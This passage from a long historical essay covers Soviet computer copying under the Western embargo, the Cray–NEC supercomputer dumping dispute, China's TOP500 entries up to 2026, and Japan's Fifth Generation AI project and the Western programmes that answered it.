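| 1986 | Semiconductor industry as a whole | 8 to 9 years | Merton, citing the CIA |

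These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. The 1986 figure for chips shows a much longer lag than the 1984 one, but it covers a whole industry, while the earlier figures cover first deliveries. The CIA thought that counting quality and quantity would add several years to most of its 1985 estimates of the lag, and about four years to the one for mainframes. Its analysts had no direct access to the newer Ryad machines and relied on published Soviet figures, which they considered optimistic.

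### Why copying kept the Soviets behind

Soviet engineers could start copying a design only after IBM had finished it. They then had to collect the documents, adapt the circuits to Soviet components, get the software running and prepare a factory. This took seven or eight years for the first Ryad family and about as long for the second. When the first Ryad machines reached users, IBM was already delivering the System/370. The Soviets never copied machines faster than IBM designed new ones, so they could not catch up.

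Soviet engineers also couldn't learn from a finished machine how to make the next one. Goodman defines technology as the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use a product, and most of that know-how isn't visible in the product. Engineers can trace a foreign chip's circuit, but they can't see how its maker kept the defect rate low. Soviet factories found it hard to put a whole processor on one chip, so designers often combined several simpler chips, even in types of circuit where Western firms considered this inefficient. Technical problems, including overheating circuits, delayed one large Ryad model from the first family to the second.

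The Soviets sometimes could not make full use of the technology they bought. In the 1970s a Japanese company built them a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires, and supplied enough documentation to build others. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. It also reported that the Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, the year it handed over the plant.

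A larger civilian market might have corrected some of this. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. As with Japanese and American memory chips, volume mattered because manufacturers with long production runs quickly learn which steps ruin the most chips. Sales also pay for the next design. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller argues that the vast American civilian market allowed larger research budgets, while the Soviets had no such market. Zelenograd's main customer was the military, which couldn't buy chips by the million, though it could insist that they work.

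Copying doesn't always have this result. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers compatible with IBM's, and later obtained the software licences that the Soviets had failed to get. Samsung also started with licensed technology. These firms had legal access to know-how, and customers who could go elsewhere if the product was bad. The Soviet gap was already growing before 1967, as Bodrova and Kalinov show, so the decision to copy can't have started it. Copying may even have held the lag in mainframes steady, since the lag was about the same for both Ryad families, but the Soviets gave up any realistic chance of taking the lead.

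### How much the embargo mattered

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked despite its leaks. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, also considers the embargo important, but focuses on the effects of relaxing it. In 1967 Washington loosened its rules enough to allow licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months, Soviet leaders moved money from their own computer research to acquiring foreign designs. Cappiello argues that the two policies together widened the technology gap far more than either side expected and hastened the collapse of communism. On this account, relaxing the embargo caused some of its greatest damage because Moscow came to depend on technology that its adversary could withhold.

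Others assign most of the blame to the Soviet system. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a RAND Corporation study of a decade of Soviet efforts to reform research, concluded that obstacles inside the country "dwarf" the effects of any embargo the West could devise. The CIA identified many such obstacles. Planners could not react quickly when a new design needed different parts, and secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work. Factory managers had output quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new product. Some officials also feared that wide access to computers would weaken their control of information. In 1986, the agency considered export controls only "possibly" a cause of the Soviet lag in chips.

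*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) finds that the Soviet gap with the West did not narrow during the 1970s, although controls were relaxed in 1969. It also notes that Washington refused less than 5 percent of applications to export to the Soviet Union in 1978. Both facts suggest that the embargo was not the main cause of the gap, but neither is conclusive, because the most advanced equipment stayed under control and firms may not have applied for licences they expected to be refused. Soviet organisations also often made poor use of the equipment they did get. Xerox sold them 4,000 photocopiers, many of which stood idle, and a survey in 1975 found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

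Weak demand explains the early years better than the later ones. Levin recalled that in the 1960s hardly any Soviet organisation could name a problem that urgently needed a computer. Galeev and Sastry describe a later period when a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Demand existed by then, but users had no way to turn it into better Soviet machines. They competed for imports, often bidding against one another.

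The embargo probably lengthened the lag, especially in manufacturing equipment, and raised the price of whatever the Soviets bought illegally. But it was not the main cause of the lag, since the gap had opened before copying began, and the experience in Yerevan suggests that more access would have helped only modestly. Gustafson still saw a clear case for controls on military technology, because the Soviets were skilled enough in that field to learn from what they bought, and the quieter submarines support his view.

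### The end of the contest

According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), Mikhail Gorbachev chose microelectronics and computers as two of the technologies to revive the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. When its armed forces broke up, Zelenograd lost its main customer. Scientists left, and the new Russian government gave priority to energy and raw materials. The lag in computing had weakened the Soviet economy, but the computer industry collapsed largely because the state that funded it no longer existed.

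The Western governments closed CoCom in 1994. They had kept their lead in computers, which the Pentagon valued because better electronics helped NATO offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, as Asia Times reports. Russia later came to rely on chips from Taiwan and South Korea. But the Soviet collapse gave Western companies no major technology to take over, and there had been little trade to lose. American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union were worth $183 million in 1979, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold there. The embargo also could not protect American companies from competitors in allied countries, as their losses to Japan in memory chips had shown.

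## Vector supercomputers: Cray against the Japanese makers

NEC and Fujitsu, which competed with American firms in memory chips, also built supercomputers, the most powerful computers of their day. Until about 1990, almost every supercomputer was a vector machine. An ordinary processor adds two lists of numbers one pair at a time, with new instructions for each pair. A vector processor treats each list as a single object, called a vector, and adds them with one instruction. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997), this design suits simulations of complex systems over time, such as a jet engine from take-off to landing or the climate over several decades.

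The American company Cray Research introduced its first vector machine, the Cray-1, in 1976 and led the market from then on. Its most important customers were governments, which used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and forecast the weather. A government that relied on foreign machines for this work would have had to trust another country to keep supplying them. In the United States, "Buy American" rules covered the Pentagon's purchases and classified ones. Even in 2000, American government agencies accounted for about 54 percent of Cray's revenue, according to its *Form 10-K/A for Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2000* (2001).

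The first trade disputes over supercomputers concerned sales in Japan, where public universities and laboratories seldom bought American machines, partly because Japanese makers gave them discounts that Cray could not match. The two governments agreed on more open purchasing procedures in 1987. Little changed, and in 1989 Washington listed Japan's supercomputer purchasing among the trade barriers it threatened to answer with sanctions. A second agreement, in 1990, required Japanese agencies to judge machines more by their measured performance and tried to discourage extreme discounts. American makers had about 30 percent of the Japanese market by 1997, according to *Anti-dumping Laws Trash Supercomputer Competition* (Dumler, 1997), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute.

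### The contract in Colorado

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Boulder, Colorado, runs large climate models for American universities. In March 1995 it invited 14 manufacturers, 12 of them American, to bid for a contract worth about $35 million over five years. NCAR wanted a computer that could sustain 5 gigaflops, or five billion arithmetic operations a second, on its climate model by October 1996, and one that could sustain about 25 gigaflops by October 1998.

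Buzbee (1998), who ran NCAR's computing division, gives the centre's account of the bidding in *Correspondence from Bill Buzbee*. NEC, bidding through an American contractor, offered four 32-processor SX-4 machines. A prototype sustained about 13 gigaflops on the test for 1996 and 17 on the harder test for 1998, which was short of the 1998 target. Buzbee still called the SX-4 by far the fastest computer the organisation had evaluated.

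Cray offered eight computers of five models, most for delivery in August 1998. Its first offer centred on a machine that it was still designing. NCAR calculated that this machine could not reach the promised speed, and Cray checked the calculation, agreed and substituted other equipment. About two weeks before the test, Cray said it could not demonstrate its new flagship, the T90, because of faults in the memory system. It ran the test on an older C90 instead and reached 5.4 gigaflops. The one system that Cray could demonstrate made up about a tenth of the capacity on offer, and Cray planned to remove it in 1998.

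NCAR chose NEC in May 1996. Buzbee later told the trade commission that Cray lost because its offer carried "unacceptable technical risk", and that without NEC in the competition NCAR would have accepted only Cray's shorter, three-year offer. This explains why NCAR preferred the NEC machines, but NEC could still have been dumping them, since a firm can sell a better machine below cost.

Dumler writes that no federally funded agency had previously decided to buy a foreign supercomputer. Before NCAR announced its choice, two members of Congress from Minnesota and Wisconsin had pressed the Commerce Department, at Cray's urging, to investigate Cray's competitors. Three days after the announcement, the department warned in a letter that the contract might violate the dumping law. Cray filed its formal complaint on July 29, 1996.

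### A margin of 454 percent

To calculate a dumping margin, the Commerce Department subtracts the export price from what it considers the product's normal value, then divides the difference by the export price. A margin of 454 percent therefore means the department valued NEC's machines at about five and a half times the price NEC had offered. The department usually takes both numbers from the accused company's records, which it checks, but it had no such records for NEC.

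NEC refused to answer the U.S. Department of Commerce's questionnaire. According to the department's *Notice of Preliminary Determination of Sales at Less Than Fair Value* (1997), NEC's lawyer wrote that the company would withhold its answers until an independent "special master" took over the investigation. NEC also asked the Court of International Trade to stop the case. Dumler reports that the court declined because the department routinely confers with companies before they file complaints.

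American law allows the department to fill gaps with "facts available", and to choose facts unfavourable to a company that hasn't cooperated. The department took the export price from NEC's final offer to NCAR, which was public. For the normal value, it used the estimate in Cray's complaint, in which Cray had estimated NEC's costs from its own recent spending on building similar machines. The 454 percent therefore came from comparing NEC's price with Cray's costs. If NEC could build a supercomputer more cheaply than Cray, the method counted the saving as dumping. The department reviewed the estimate and found it reliable, but the evidence it described included NEC's sales brochure and the value of the contract, neither of which could show what NEC had spent.

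Fujitsu cooperated for longer. It answered several rounds of questions before withdrawing in May 1997, saying it couldn't supply all the cost data by the deadline. Cray's complaint gave no dumping margin for Fujitsu. Cray had alleged only that Fujitsu delivered a four-processor machine to Western Geophysical, an oil exploration company, without being paid for it, and later admitted that this was wrong.

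The U.S. Department of Commerce then searched published articles for a price, according to its *Notice of Final Determination of Sales at Less Than Fair Value* (1997). Two Japanese business publications had reported a figure of $2 million, which one of them described as the list price. The department compared this with Cray's estimate for the NEC system, adjusted for the number of processors, and arrived at a rate of 173.08 percent. If the price was close to $2 million, that rate implies a normal value of roughly $5.5 million. Fujitsu's rate was thus based on Cray's estimate of another company's costs. Cray had proposed a rate of 388.74 percent, which the department rejected as speculative.

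The department averaged the two rates to get 313.54 percent for every other Japanese maker, although only NEC and Fujitsu had ever made competing bids in the United States. Dumler considers the procedure rigged, and points out that the department upheld 804 of the 837 dumping complaints it received between 1980 and 1997. That share may be high partly because companies avoid filing weak complaints. The supercomputer dumping rates look unreliable mainly because of how the department arrived at them, and NEC and Fujitsu were partly responsible for that.

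The sale that caused the dispute never took place. La Rocque and Odessey (2001) report in *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers* that NCAR cancelled its deal with NEC a few weeks before the final ruling, after the National Science Foundation decided not to contribute money.

### Was Cray in danger?

The United States can impose dumping duties only if the International Trade Commission, a separate agency, finds that the imports injure or threaten to injure an American industry. The commission's finding depended partly on how it defined the industry. Cray was the only American maker of vector supercomputers and wanted the commission to consider only those machines. NEC and Fujitsu wanted it to include parallel machines, which divide a problem among many processors, because several other American companies made them.

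The commission sided with Cray. Customers used both kinds of machine in 15 of the 20 categories of work it examined, but moving software from one kind to the other took much effort, and some programs then ran much more slowly. In October 1997 the commission found a threat of injury but no injury so far. The resulting order (Federal Register, 1997) set the duties at the department's rates.

In December 1998 Judge Donald Pogue of the Court of International Trade upheld most of the International Trade Commission's decision but sent the case back. He found that the commission had not shown that dumped imports would themselves contribute materially to the harm it predicted, and had not properly explained why they would hold down American prices. Akin Gump's *U.S. Court of International Trade Reverses ITC Decision in Antidumping Dispute* (1998), a press release from Fujitsu's lawyers, presents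 the ruling as a reversal.

The commission reached the same conclusion in May 1999, by three votes to one. In the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers From Japan (Views on Remand)* (1999), the majority argued that imports did not have to be the main threat to Cray; they only had to contribute more than minimally to the threat. The majority attributed the damage Cray had already suffered largely to three other causes: governments had bought fewer supercomputers since the Cold War, some customers had moved to parallel machines, and Cray had spent heavily on reorganising.

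The majority thought parallel machines were mainly a problem at the cheap end of the market, for systems costing $300,000 to $1 million. The Japanese were competing for the most profitable systems, which cost $1 million to $40 million. This was a reasonable reading of sales up to 1997, but the majority underestimated how far up the market parallel machines would move.

### Many ordinary processors

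A vector supercomputer contained perhaps a few dozen processors, usually with custom-made chips, while a parallel machine could have hundreds or thousands of standard microprocessors. Each microprocessor worked on its own part of the problem and sent results to the others over a network. Parallel machines were hard to program because the programmer had to divide up the work and manage the movement of data. If the parts needed to exchange results constantly, the processors spent much of their time waiting.

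Vector processors lost to standard chips on cost, even though each vector processor was still much faster. In 1996 and 1997 NCAR ran its climate model on five American microprocessors and found that each delivered between 7 and 17 percent of the speed of one SX-4 processor. Buzbee wrote that the ratio had stayed at about ten to one for a decade. But manufacturers could spread the cost of designing a microprocessor over huge sales of personal computers and workstations, while Cray in 2001 was servicing supercomputers at only about 200 sites. Once ten or more standard processors cost less than one custom processor, a customer whose program divided easily had little reason to buy a vector machine. High sales volume had given chipmakers the same advantage in the memory market and had helped the United States lead the Soviet Union in computing.

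The change is visible in the TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest reported computers twice a year since 1993. Its usual test, Linpack, times a computer as it solves a very large set of linear equations. Vector machines made up roughly two-thirds of the first list, in June 1993, and less than a tenth by 2003. Counts by manufacturer show the change less clearly. Dumler found 131 Cray machines on the list in 1996 and 59 from NEC and Fujitsu combined, but by then Cray was selling parallel machines too, including the T3E, which was introduced that year and could have up to 2,048 processors.

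The duties were meant to protect American vector machines, but they also gave at least one American laboratory a reason to stop using vector machines. Buzbee had told the commission that if it blocked the Japanese machines, NCAR's best hope would be to switch to parallel systems, which several American companies sold. By November 1997 NCAR was planning to install one with 128 processors. Buzbee expected it to sustain only about 5 gigaflops on the centre's main climate model, while weather centres in Canada, Australia and Europe were installing systems that could sustain 20 to 100. At 5 gigaflops, one planned set of simulations covering 5,280 years of climate would take more than four years to run.

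### Cray and NEC settle

Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, bought Cray Research in 1996. In April 2000 it sold the business to Tera Computer, a Seattle company with about 125 employees and one product in development, and Tera renamed itself Cray Inc. The terms of sale barred the new owner from transferring Cray's products to certain competitors, including NEC, for up to three years, but didn't bar it from selling NEC's products.

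In February 2001 Cray and NEC agreed that Cray would be the exclusive distributor of NEC's SX-5 vector supercomputers and their successors in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Cray could also sell them elsewhere, in competition with NEC. NEC agreed to buy $25 million of Cray's non-voting preferred stock, according to SpaceDaily. This was a large sum for Cray, whose shares held by outside investors were worth about $66 million that March.

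Cray could not sell NEC's machines in the United States under the distribution agreement while the duties kept them out. On February 27 Cray, which had once accused NEC of dumping, asked the Commerce Department to remove the duties. Because Cray was still the only American producer, its loss of interest in the duties was sufficient grounds for removing them. No interested party objected, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2001), and the department revoked the order on May 3, effective from the previous October.

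The settlement was a synthesis, though companies arranged it and the American government only had to approve Cray's request. The duties probably helped Cray get good terms, because NEC needed Cray's cooperation to sell in the United States at all. The agreement was also easier to accept because fewer customers wanted vector machines by then. La Rocque and Odessey, writing for the State Department's news service in 2001, noted that many users no longer needed supercomputers because they could process information just as quickly by linking other computers.

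### The Earth Simulator

Japan still had one great success with vector machines. In April 1997, while the dumping case was in progress, Japan's Science and Technology Agency started a project to build the Earth Simulator, a computer for modelling the climate and the Earth's interior, with about $400 million in funding over five years. NEC won the contract and supplied 5,120 vector processors. The machine reached the top of the TOP500 list in June 2002 with a speed of 35.9 teraflops (trillion operations a second), nearly five times as fast as the American machine it replaced, a parallel computer for nuclear weapons research.

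The size of the lead shocked American scientists. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, compared the machine to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, and called it "Computenik". Congress passed a law in 2004 to support research on the most powerful computers. That November, IBM's Blue Gene/L, a machine with tens of thousands of modest, low-power processors, regained the top place for the United States. IBM had started the project before anyone had seen what the Earth Simulator could do, so the shock can't explain the American recovery, although it probably made funding easier to get.

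The Earth Simulator also failed to revive the vector market. It showed that a vector machine could still be the fastest computer in the world if a government paid for it, but few other customers had $400 million to spend or a climate model that needed such a machine.

### China joins and leaves the list

American concern then moved from Japan to China, whose three top-ranked supercomputers of the 2010s were all parallel machines. According to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), Tianhe-1 took first place in 2010, Tianhe-2 held it for six consecutive lists from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight held it for four in 2016 and 2017.

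The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 ran on processors from the American company Intel. In 2015 the US Commerce Department required American companies to get a licence before supplying Tianhe-2's operators and three other Chinese institutions, arguing that their supercomputers contributed to nuclear weapons work. This blocked a planned upgrade to newer Intel chips. Sunway TaihuLight appeared the following year with Chinese processors. Its engineers had begun developing their own chips years before the restrictions, but the restrictions gave Beijing a strong reason to continue the effort.

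By late 2019 China had more than 220 of the 500 listed systems, almost twice as many as the United States. Then its laboratories largely stopped submitting new ones. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes a three-year absence and links it to tighter American controls on chips. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates the last Chinese Linpack submission to 2019, which would make the gap about seven years. Submitting a result is voluntary, and a detailed entry can reveal which processors a laboratory has and who supplied them, so a laboratory under American restrictions, or likely to face them, had good reason not to submit one.

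Chinese laboratories kept building large machines. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, for a calculation on a new Sunway system that had never appeared on the Top500 list of the fastest supercomputers. Foreign specialists had to estimate its speed from scientific papers.

China returned to first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a new entry from Shenzhen. TOP500 (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or more than two quintillion operations a second, over 20 percent faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. It has about 45,000 Chinese-designed processors with 304 cores each. *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (Popa, 2026) reports that it contains no chips from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. Most leading machines use separate graphics processors to speed up the work, but LineShine's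 designers put similar calculating units inside the main processors.

Parallel machines still have their old weakness, even at this speed. On a second test, which depends much more on moving data between memory and processors, LineShine had the best score in the world, but that score was 22 petaflops, about 1 percent of its Linpack result.

*Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats LineShine as evidence that China can overcome export controls. That is fair for building one very fast machine, but one result doesn't establish how many of LineShine's processors China can make, or at what cost. The editorial also wrongly suggests that no earlier machine had led the list without relying on Intel, AMD or Nvidia. The Earth Simulator did so with NEC's processors, and China's own TaihuLight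 did so with Chinese ones.

LineShine kept first place on the November 2026 list. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems on it and 18 Chinese ones. TOP500 (2026) notes that China reported no other big system. It is more likely that Chinese laboratories disclose very little than that China lost most of its supercomputing industry while building the world's fastest computer.

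The list has also become a weaker guide to who has the most computing power. The November edition had 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres, which are taking much of the new hardware. The owners of these centres don't have to submit results either. In the 1990s Cray could read NEC's offer to NCAR in a public notice, down to the number of machines, but an American official in 2026 can't learn what China has built from a public ranking.

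## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the first AI race

In 1982 MITI, the Japanese industry ministry, started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Engineers told the first four generations apart by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips with very large numbers of transistors. The fifth would differ in how it worked, with many processors drawing conclusions at the same time from a large body of facts and rules.

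MITI had already helped Japanese firms succeed in memory chips. Hewitt (2009) writes in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* that the ministry hoped to extend this success to the whole computer industry and overtake IBM. It also wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied American technology.

According to Koichi Furukawa, a project researcher whose account Kahaner (1993) reproduces in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, the planners held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. They settled on a thousand-processor prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, at a time when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

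The government and the computer companies set up an institute, ICOT, to do the work. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the companies for three years each, according to American AI researcher John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). The project eventually cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). By comparison, IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

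### Programs made of facts and rules

In most programming languages, the programmer lists the steps the computer should take. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. The idea grew out of automated theorem proving, as *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* explains. ICOT began with Prolog, a logic programming language based on the work of Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London. A Prolog program can be as short as this:

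```
parent(anna, boris).
parent(boris, clara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Anna is a parent of Boris, and Boris is a parent of Clara. The third is a rule, in which `:-` means "if". X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Anna's grandchildren, a user types `grandparent(anna, Who)`. Prolog applies the rule with Anna as X, finds that Boris is her child and that Clara is his, and returns "clara". The programmer didn't have to specify how to search for a grandchild. The same three lines can also find Clara's grandparents.

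If Anna had another child, who had no children and was listed in the program before Boris, Prolog would try that child, fail, then go back and try Boris. A parallel machine could try both at once, so logic programming seemed well suited to a computer with a thousand processors.

But Prolog gave programmers no way to describe processes that run side by side and exchange results, so ICOT switched to a new language, KL1, built on a design by its researcher Kazunori Ueda. Furukawa considered Ueda's design the most important achievement behind the project's success. A KL1 process that has several ways to continue commits to one and discards the others. This makes parallel work much easier to manage, but it gives up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive. A program that committed to Anna's childless child would never reach Boris unless the programmer had written out the search by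 hand. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) notes that ICOT seems to have hoped to restore the search later but never did, and that researchers outside Japan did the work on parallel Prolog instead.

### The threat as Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw it

Edward Feigenbaum was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists such as chemists or doctors. In an invited speech at the October 1981 Tokyo conference where Japan announced the project, he praised the plan and called for more international collaboration. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), he then travelled around American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

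In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which became the best-known statement of the threat. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth. Japan had few natural resources, so they thought it had to seek the lead in the "knowledge industry", and that success would make it the world's dominant industrial power. The United States, they warned, might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large national programme in response and said that American defence depended on it.

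The weakest point of the argument was that it depended on the Japanese project succeeding. McCarthy, who had created LISP, the standard language of American AI research, expected ICOT to build its parallel machines without much trouble. But reasoning with common sense would take scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". Another AI researcher, Joseph Weizenbaum, pointed out that American colleagues had made nearly identical claims for their own machines in 1958.

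Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used Japan to revive the funding that American AI had lost in the early 1970s after its researchers promised too much. Feigenbaum may also have believed his own warning about Japan, which was planning to spend heavily on ideas close to his, and he had good reason to think those ideas would succeed.

### The programmes abroad

Foreign governments and companies responded quickly, and the government programmes were larger. In the United States, 13 corporations formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas, under Admiral Bobby Inman. McCarthy distrusted government plans for research but welcomed MCC because industry was paying for it.

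| Programme | Run by | Dates | Budget | Source for budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | 1982–1993 | $417 million | Ishikawa |
| Strategic Computing | United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Roland and Shiman |
| Alvey | Britain | 1984–1990 | $500 million | Garvey |
| ESPRIT | European Community | From 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years | Garvey |

Together the three Western programmes cost about seven times as much as the Japanese one, but they covered a good deal of computing besides AI. Some of the Western spending was also a response to other Western spending. Garvey writes that the size of the American programme inspired the even larger ESPRIT. Britain could have joined the Fifth Generation project, since Japan had invited it. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and Britain then set up Alvey.

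DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran the Strategic Computing program. *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, starting with $50 million in 1984 and reaching $150 million by 1986. DARPA planned a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group. To explain the need for such machines, it described a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The enemy sent four planes in a group, which split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers at home took several days to correct it.

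*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) calls MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT direct consequences of the Japanese project. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives Japan a smaller part in the origins of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted money for computer research and thought that chips and software were ready for a large advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, connected Kahn's idea to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. The Falklands War of 1982 had also shown how vulnerable a major power could be to smart weapons. Roland and Shiman interviewed the people involved and saw many of the agency's records, so their account is probably the better one for the American case. DARPA might well have asked for the money anyway, but worry about Japan made it easier to get.

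### Why so few people used ICOT's machines

ICOT built parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, about half the number planned. They divided work efficiently among their processors. A theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. But in 1993 Furukawa was still forecasting that a machine capable of a billion inferences a second would arrive around 2000.

Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors were becoming faster every year. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) acknowledges that critics could call it naive to try to leapfrog these chips with a computer designed for one kind of language. ICOT's processors had almost no customers outside the project, so, like custom vector processors, they could not keep up with mass-market chips.

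The special hardware also kept people from using the software. Large KL1 programs needed one of ICOT's own machines. A version for ordinary Unix computers was suitable for learning the language but too slow and limited for serious work.

ICOT also had not shown why a business should want the programs. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, thought that its applications proved the approach practical but not superior, mainly because researchers had developed them in an artificial setting rather than for people who needed them. Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a similar European laboratory, suggested in *Report on FGCS Project* that ICOT write a payroll package. This would have been a good test, because every company needs payroll and it involves many rules that differ from one employer to the next.

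### The collapse of the expert-systems market

In 1983 McCarthy said that expert systems were beginning to produce results that companies would pay for. But the systems were what programmers call brittle. They could do well on cases their rules covered and fail badly on a slightly different one, because they had no general knowledge of the world. Adding rules for the new case helped only until the next unexpected one, and someone had to make sure the new rules didn't conflict with the old ones.

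DARPA's plan included common sense among the kinds of knowledge that expert systems could "mechanize". McCarthy, who had spent years on the problem, had a more accurate view. By the late 1980s, many companies that had tried expert systems were disappointed. Garvey quotes the longtime AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who thought it unfair to blame managers for failing to sell "a product that did not perform as promised". Makers of specialized LISP computers also suffered, because customers could now run rule-based programs on cheaper general-purpose machines.

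Japanese companies had also tried expert systems, but according to the government-backed body that had planned the Fifth Generation project, nobody expected AI to spread much further until developers had established techniques for building it.

### An end without a treaty or a winner

A June 1992 *New York Times* article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the Japanese government was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper took this as a sign that the project was "fizzling". Shapiro saw the offer as part of the plan, because ICOT had promised from the start to share its results. Both can be right, because MITI had always intended to share research but would probably have been less generous with software that Japanese computer makers wanted to sell.

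ICOT closed the main project in March 1993 and spent two more years adapting its software to ordinary computers. Japan's economic slump doesn't explain the ending. MITI spent about 7 billion yen a year on the project from 1989 to 1991, up from about 5.5 billion a year in the four years to 1988. It also paid for an extra year of evaluation and improvement, and it was already starting another computer programme, Real World Computing.

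Strategic Computing ended in the same year, without producing the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers kept the successful parts, renamed the effort "high performance computing" and chose new scientific goals. Much of the research continued under the new name, and only the emphasis on AI disappeared. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, in Times Higher Education, says the program "died rather quietly", which is closer to what happened than War on the Rocks's description of it as a collapse.

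The race ended mainly because the market shifted, although the knowledge-processing machines at stake never really had a market. Both governments had treated these machines as the key to the computer industry. By 1992 the industry was growing rapidly without them, and neither side had any reason to keep racing.

### The verdicts

American computer scientists generally remembered the project as a failure, and many claimed to have seen through it from the beginning. They had a case on its economic results. In 1992 Bibel, who admired the project, put its economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he expected more in the long run. Fuchi said that critics had called the plan too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had not met its grand goals.

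The technical record looks better. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes the goal as developing methods for processing knowledge on parallel computers, and ICOT did so. It also produced new languages, theorem provers and programs for legal reasoning. But the goal Ueda describes is much narrower than the one that had frightened foreign governments.

The strongest argument for the project is its effect on the people who worked on it. Bibel credits it with training hundreds of young Japanese researchers. Tick, who worked at ICOT for a year, recalls engineers from rival companies working together, using e-mail, publishing abroad and earning doctorates in unusual numbers. Several later changed employers, which was rare in Japan. Tick still wondered whether each generation needed a national project to bring such people together, and admitted that they could have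 learned about processor design by building something more conventional. These evaluators were mostly sympathetic to the project, which gives their doubts more weight.

### Racing against an announcement

In 1983 Western governments had little to react to except a Japanese plan. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* describes an initial shock, followed by a quick reorientation of Western research to match the Japanese programme. ICOT was open about its work. It invited foreigners to its conferences and laboratories, and anyone who asked could learn that it had started with about 40 researchers. But nobody, including the Japanese, knew whether the ideas would work.

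A ten-year plan is hard to discredit in its second year, and people seeking money for a response can cite it immediately. The resulting programmes then acquire staff, contractors and goals of their own. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money". In Garvey's view, Western governments never held their own programmes to the standard they applied to Japan's. Roland and Shiman acknowledge that some of the research was valuable, but its value had little to do with whether Japan had ever been ahead.

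ICOT's openness may have helped the rivalry fade. By 1992 foreign researchers had used its machines and could report their strengths and weaknesses in detail, which made it hard to keep describing the machines as a threat to American industry.

*"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) compares the episode with the competition between the United States and China. The term "arms race" fits the first contest poorly, because the Japanese project had no military purpose. In 2018, Garvey suggested that the Chinese threat might be more substantial than the Japanese one, citing China's published goal of world dominance in AI by 2030 and its plan to invest heavily. The published goal is the same kind of evidence that Feigenbaum and McCorduck relied on. Actual spending would be better evidence, if outsiders could verify it.

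## From the Moon race to a shared space station

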